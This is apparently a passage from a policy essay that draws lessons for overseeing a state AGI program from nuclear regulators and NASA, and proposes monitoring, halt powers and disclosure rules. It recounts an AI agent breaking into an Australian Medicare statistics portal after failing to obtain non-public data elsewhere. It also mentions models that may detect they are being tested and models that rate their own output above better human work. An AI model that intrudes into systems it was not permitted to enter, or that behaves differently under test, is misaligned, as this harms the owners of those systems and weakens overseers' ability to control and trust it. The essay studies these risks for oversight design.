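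This weakens the case for copying the monopoly of 1946. Vermeer notes that American officials kept believing in sole ownership for years after it had become implausible, and suggests that a monopoly on frontier AI might be just as unrealistic. A government also doesn't need to own a model to stop it. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government.

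The lesson about giving a regulator its own laboratory applies even more strongly to AI, because commercial secrecy would add to state secrecy. The research group METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could at least disclose that the evidence had been redacted. In a state program, the Safety Authority would need to see such evidence in full, including anything a contractor considered a trade secret.

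The case for separating the regulator from the promoter doesn't depend on ownership, because Vance would have had the same reason to approve the Fermi reactor whoever owned it.

### Thieves can copy model weights

Nuclear inspectors can check for theft with arithmetic:

> material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 88 at the end. That leaves (100 + 20) − (30 + 88) = 2 kilograms unaccounted for, which someone has to explain. Measurement errors make the figure less certain, but a large theft should show up. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so this kind of accounting would not reveal the theft.

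Custody rules are less useful for AI than they were for atomic bombs. In the 1940s, keeping bombs in civilian hands limited what the armed forces could do with them. But a civilian agency could keep the master copy of a model while the army, or a foreign government, ran another copy.

Licensing before training becomes more important. If a regulator decides that a reactor is unsafe, the operators can shut it down and remove the fuel, but if it decides that a model is unsafe, it may not know how many copies exist. The theft of weights also makes postponing safety work riskier. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that rivals would stay close behind an AI leader even if the leader's security were as good as that at Los Alamos. A program that left its safety research until the last few months before AGI probably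 couldn't spare the time for it.

For now, regulators can enforce a license for large training runs because they can count the specialized chips that train the largest models. But Vermeer warns that hardware controls could fail if ordinary computers became good enough, and notes that export controls on encryption did not stop the software from spreading. The size limit in a charter would need regular revision as training became more efficient.

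The earlier distinction between design secrets and safety facts still holds for AI. The fact that model weights can be copied is a reason to keep them secret, but not a reason to conceal an accident.

### There is no settled test for a safe model

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first formal methods of risk analysis to American nuclear researchers during the Cold War. It warns that AI for national security is instead heading toward a race to the bottom, in which agencies accept weaker and weaker limits on risk.

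Tests can also miss simple faults. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a hospital tool that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool did well in testing because it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis, and it failed in hospitals that needed a warning before the diagnosis.

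The US AEC licensed dozens of power reactors before Rasmussen's team estimated how likely an accident was, so nuclear power differs less from AI than it seems to. But reactor engineers had reliable equations for neutrons and heat, and nobody has comparable equations for what a large model will do in a new situation. A model may also detect that it is being tested, which a reactor cannot do.

An inspector with a checklist would be less useful in an AGI program than in a power station. The lesson about the burden of proof applies even more strongly to AI, because objectors would find it harder to prove a model dangerous than Boisjoly found it to prove the O-rings unsafe. The Authority should also set its limits before it sees the results. Otherwise an AGI program could relax them after each result, as NASA's managers relaxed their limits on O-ring damage.

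### Models change faster than institutions

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, it was about an hour on mostly software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

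Congress voted to break up the US AEC 18 years after the Fermi dispute. NASA set up its technical authorities 20 years after Challenger, and India's nuclear regulator operated for 42 years before it got a statute. Even in the 20 months NASA took to declare the Starliner mishap, AI time horizons would grow 47-fold on METR's trend.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, changed the doubling time by less than 10% but found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more serious objection, which is that at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and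 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure has also been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If Naam is right, regulators have more time than METR's chart suggests, but they would still be unwise to count on 18 years.

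The speed of AI progress weakens the most hopeful lesson in the record, that democracies eventually repair a bad design after a scandal or an accident, and strengthens the case for rules that stop the program automatically. It also exposes a flaw in the yearly renewal proposed earlier, because by December the program might have models that can do tasks ten times as long as those its models could do when the legislature renewed it in January. Yearly renewal still gives legislators a useful way to end the program, but each license should also lapse as soon as a model exceeds the abilities the Authority approved.

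### Agents may replace the people who object

Outsiders learned about the core cooling problem from the US AEC's own employees. If AI agents did most of the research, an AGI program might need only a few people who knew what was happening, and its leaders could choose them for loyalty.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they are supposed to catch mistakes.

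Human colleagues cannot always be relied on to report or stop dangerous work. Vermeer points out that when a Chinese scientist created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A program could train its AI agents to report hazards, and they might do so more consistently than frightened employees. But the managers who wanted hazards kept quiet would also control the agents' training.

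Whistleblower protection would do less in a heavily automated program, which would have fewer employees to report problems, and an outside inspector with a right to enter would matter more. The remaining staff's objections should still go to someone outside the program, as they should have at NASA. A program can also record everything its AI agents do. An outsider who received those records directly would know more about an agent's work than the US AEC's commissioners ever knew about an engineer's.

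### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on emails released to parliament, which are the source of the dates.

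OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public tip inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute only heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days OpenAI had not recorded the breach, for at least 29 it knew but had not told Australia, and for nine the Australian government knew but the news had not reached the prime minister's office. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Services Australia did not contact OpenAI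 for details until 22 September. Two days later, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

In this **hypothetical** case, the agent belongs to another country's state AGI program, which also takes 54 days to notice. The table applies each design's rules to that program. The last row assumes an outside board with the powers proposed in earlier sections.

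| Design | Who hears on day 54 | Who else must hear, and when | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AEC under the 1946 Act | The contractor running the laboratory, then the general manager and commissioners | The Joint Committee, "currently", but with no fixed deadline | A majority of the commissioners; Congress, by passing a law |
| India's commission under the 1958 resolution | The laboratory's director, then the chairman | Nobody by a fixed date; the prime minister hears through the chairman | The chairman or the prime minister |
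| NASA today | The program manager and safety staff, then the administrator | Congressional committees, if they ask; the advisory panel, perhaps at its next quarterly meeting | The program manager, the administrator or the president |
| Outside safety board | The program's managers and the board's staff on site | The board by day 55; Australia immediately afterward | The program's managers; the board can refuse the next license |

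Under the 1946 design, Australia might never hear about the breach. A law modelled on the Restricted Data rules could make the agent's method secret as soon as someone wrote it down. The 1946 Act also prohibited exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy, and a similar clause for AI could make it illegal to tell Services Australia how the agent got in. The commissioners could lift the secrecy if they were willing to admit the breach. The Joint Committee would have a right to know, but the letter about the Fermi reactor shows how easily officials could delay telling it. Even if the committee heard at once, it could not order a stop by itself.

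India's design could produce the quickest response. The chairman could halt the agent with one phone call and tell the prime minister, who could ring Canberra that evening. But the chairman would be reporting a failure of his own program, and if he kept quiet, nobody else who knew about the breach would have the right to demand an answer. The auditor might not find it for years.

A program like NASA would be the most likely to tell the public eventually, because it does its ordinary work openly. But it might classify the incident as too minor. The theft of a set of health statistics might not cost enough to count as a Type A mishap, so NASA's rules might not require an independent investigation. Managers could then treat the breach as a minor fault and keep the agent running while they investigated.

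The outside board would tell Australia on about day 55, four weeks earlier than OpenAI did. Yet the example exposes two gaps in the provisions proposed so far. The 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident is useless until somebody notices the incident, and the longest delay in the real case came before OpenAI had recorded the breach. The Authority also has no express power to halt a model that it has already licensed. An advisory board like the one for American weapons plants would be weaker still, since it could only recommend a halt. A further clause would help:

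The program must record everything its AI agents do outside its own network and send the Authority a copy of the records in real time. The Authority must check these records every day. Its duty officer may immediately halt any model or agent for up to seven days, and only a majority of the Authority's members may end the halt early or extend it. If an agent enters someone else's system without permission, the Authority must immediately tell the owner and the national cybersecurity agency through a contact who is on duty at all hours.

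No human staff could read billions of runs, so the Authority would have to use AI to find the suspicious ones, and that AI would miss some. Intelligence agencies, which break into foreign systems on purpose, would also resist the clause and want an exemption. If they got one, managers could be tempted to describe an accident as an intelligence operation.

Australia would also have less leverage over a state than over OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and depends on its reputation. The prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive. A foreign government could deny everything, and would usually have immunity in Australian courts.

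### How much so few cases can prove

The record consists mostly of public failures, because accidents lead to inquiries and often lawsuits, while an engineer's quiet correction of a valve is recorded only in a logbook. The commissions may have prevented many disasters that nobody has counted. Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding mistakes, so an open agency such as NASA can look worse than a secret one.

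A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an accident has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with the record. For the US Navy's 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, that limit is about one in 2,300 per reactor-year, which is low but still higher than the risk Rasmussen's draft estimated for civilian reactors. For a single AGI program that has run for five years without a disaster, the limit is 45% a year, so its record can't rule out an almost even chance of disaster every year.

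No one can isolate the effect of a single rule either, because in each case the design, the culture and the budget changed or failed together. When Congress split the US AEC, the new regulator kept much of the old staff, utilities were already cancelling reactors, and public opinion was changing. After Three Mile Island, the government tightened its rules and the industry created its own safety institute, so either change could explain later improvements. After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint, reorganized its safety office and flew less often. India's nuclear regulator lacked both independence and money.

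The writers Hatz reviews acknowledge similar problems. Vermeer quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". We can't observe what would have happened if Congress had split the US AEC in 1957, and the surviving documents may be a biased sample.

A few cases can still disprove a general claim. Oppenheimer's case counts against the claim that eminent experts with access to top officials always get a fair hearing. Documents can also show directly why people acted as they did. Haywood's memo, for example, gives lawsuits as a reason for secrecy. And a failure that appears in different organizations is less likely to be a coincidence. The US AEC and the Soviet reactor ministry had different laws and politics, but both kept safety findings from people who needed them. This justifies a precaution against the same failure in an AGI program, though it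 doesn't show how much safer the precaution would make the program.
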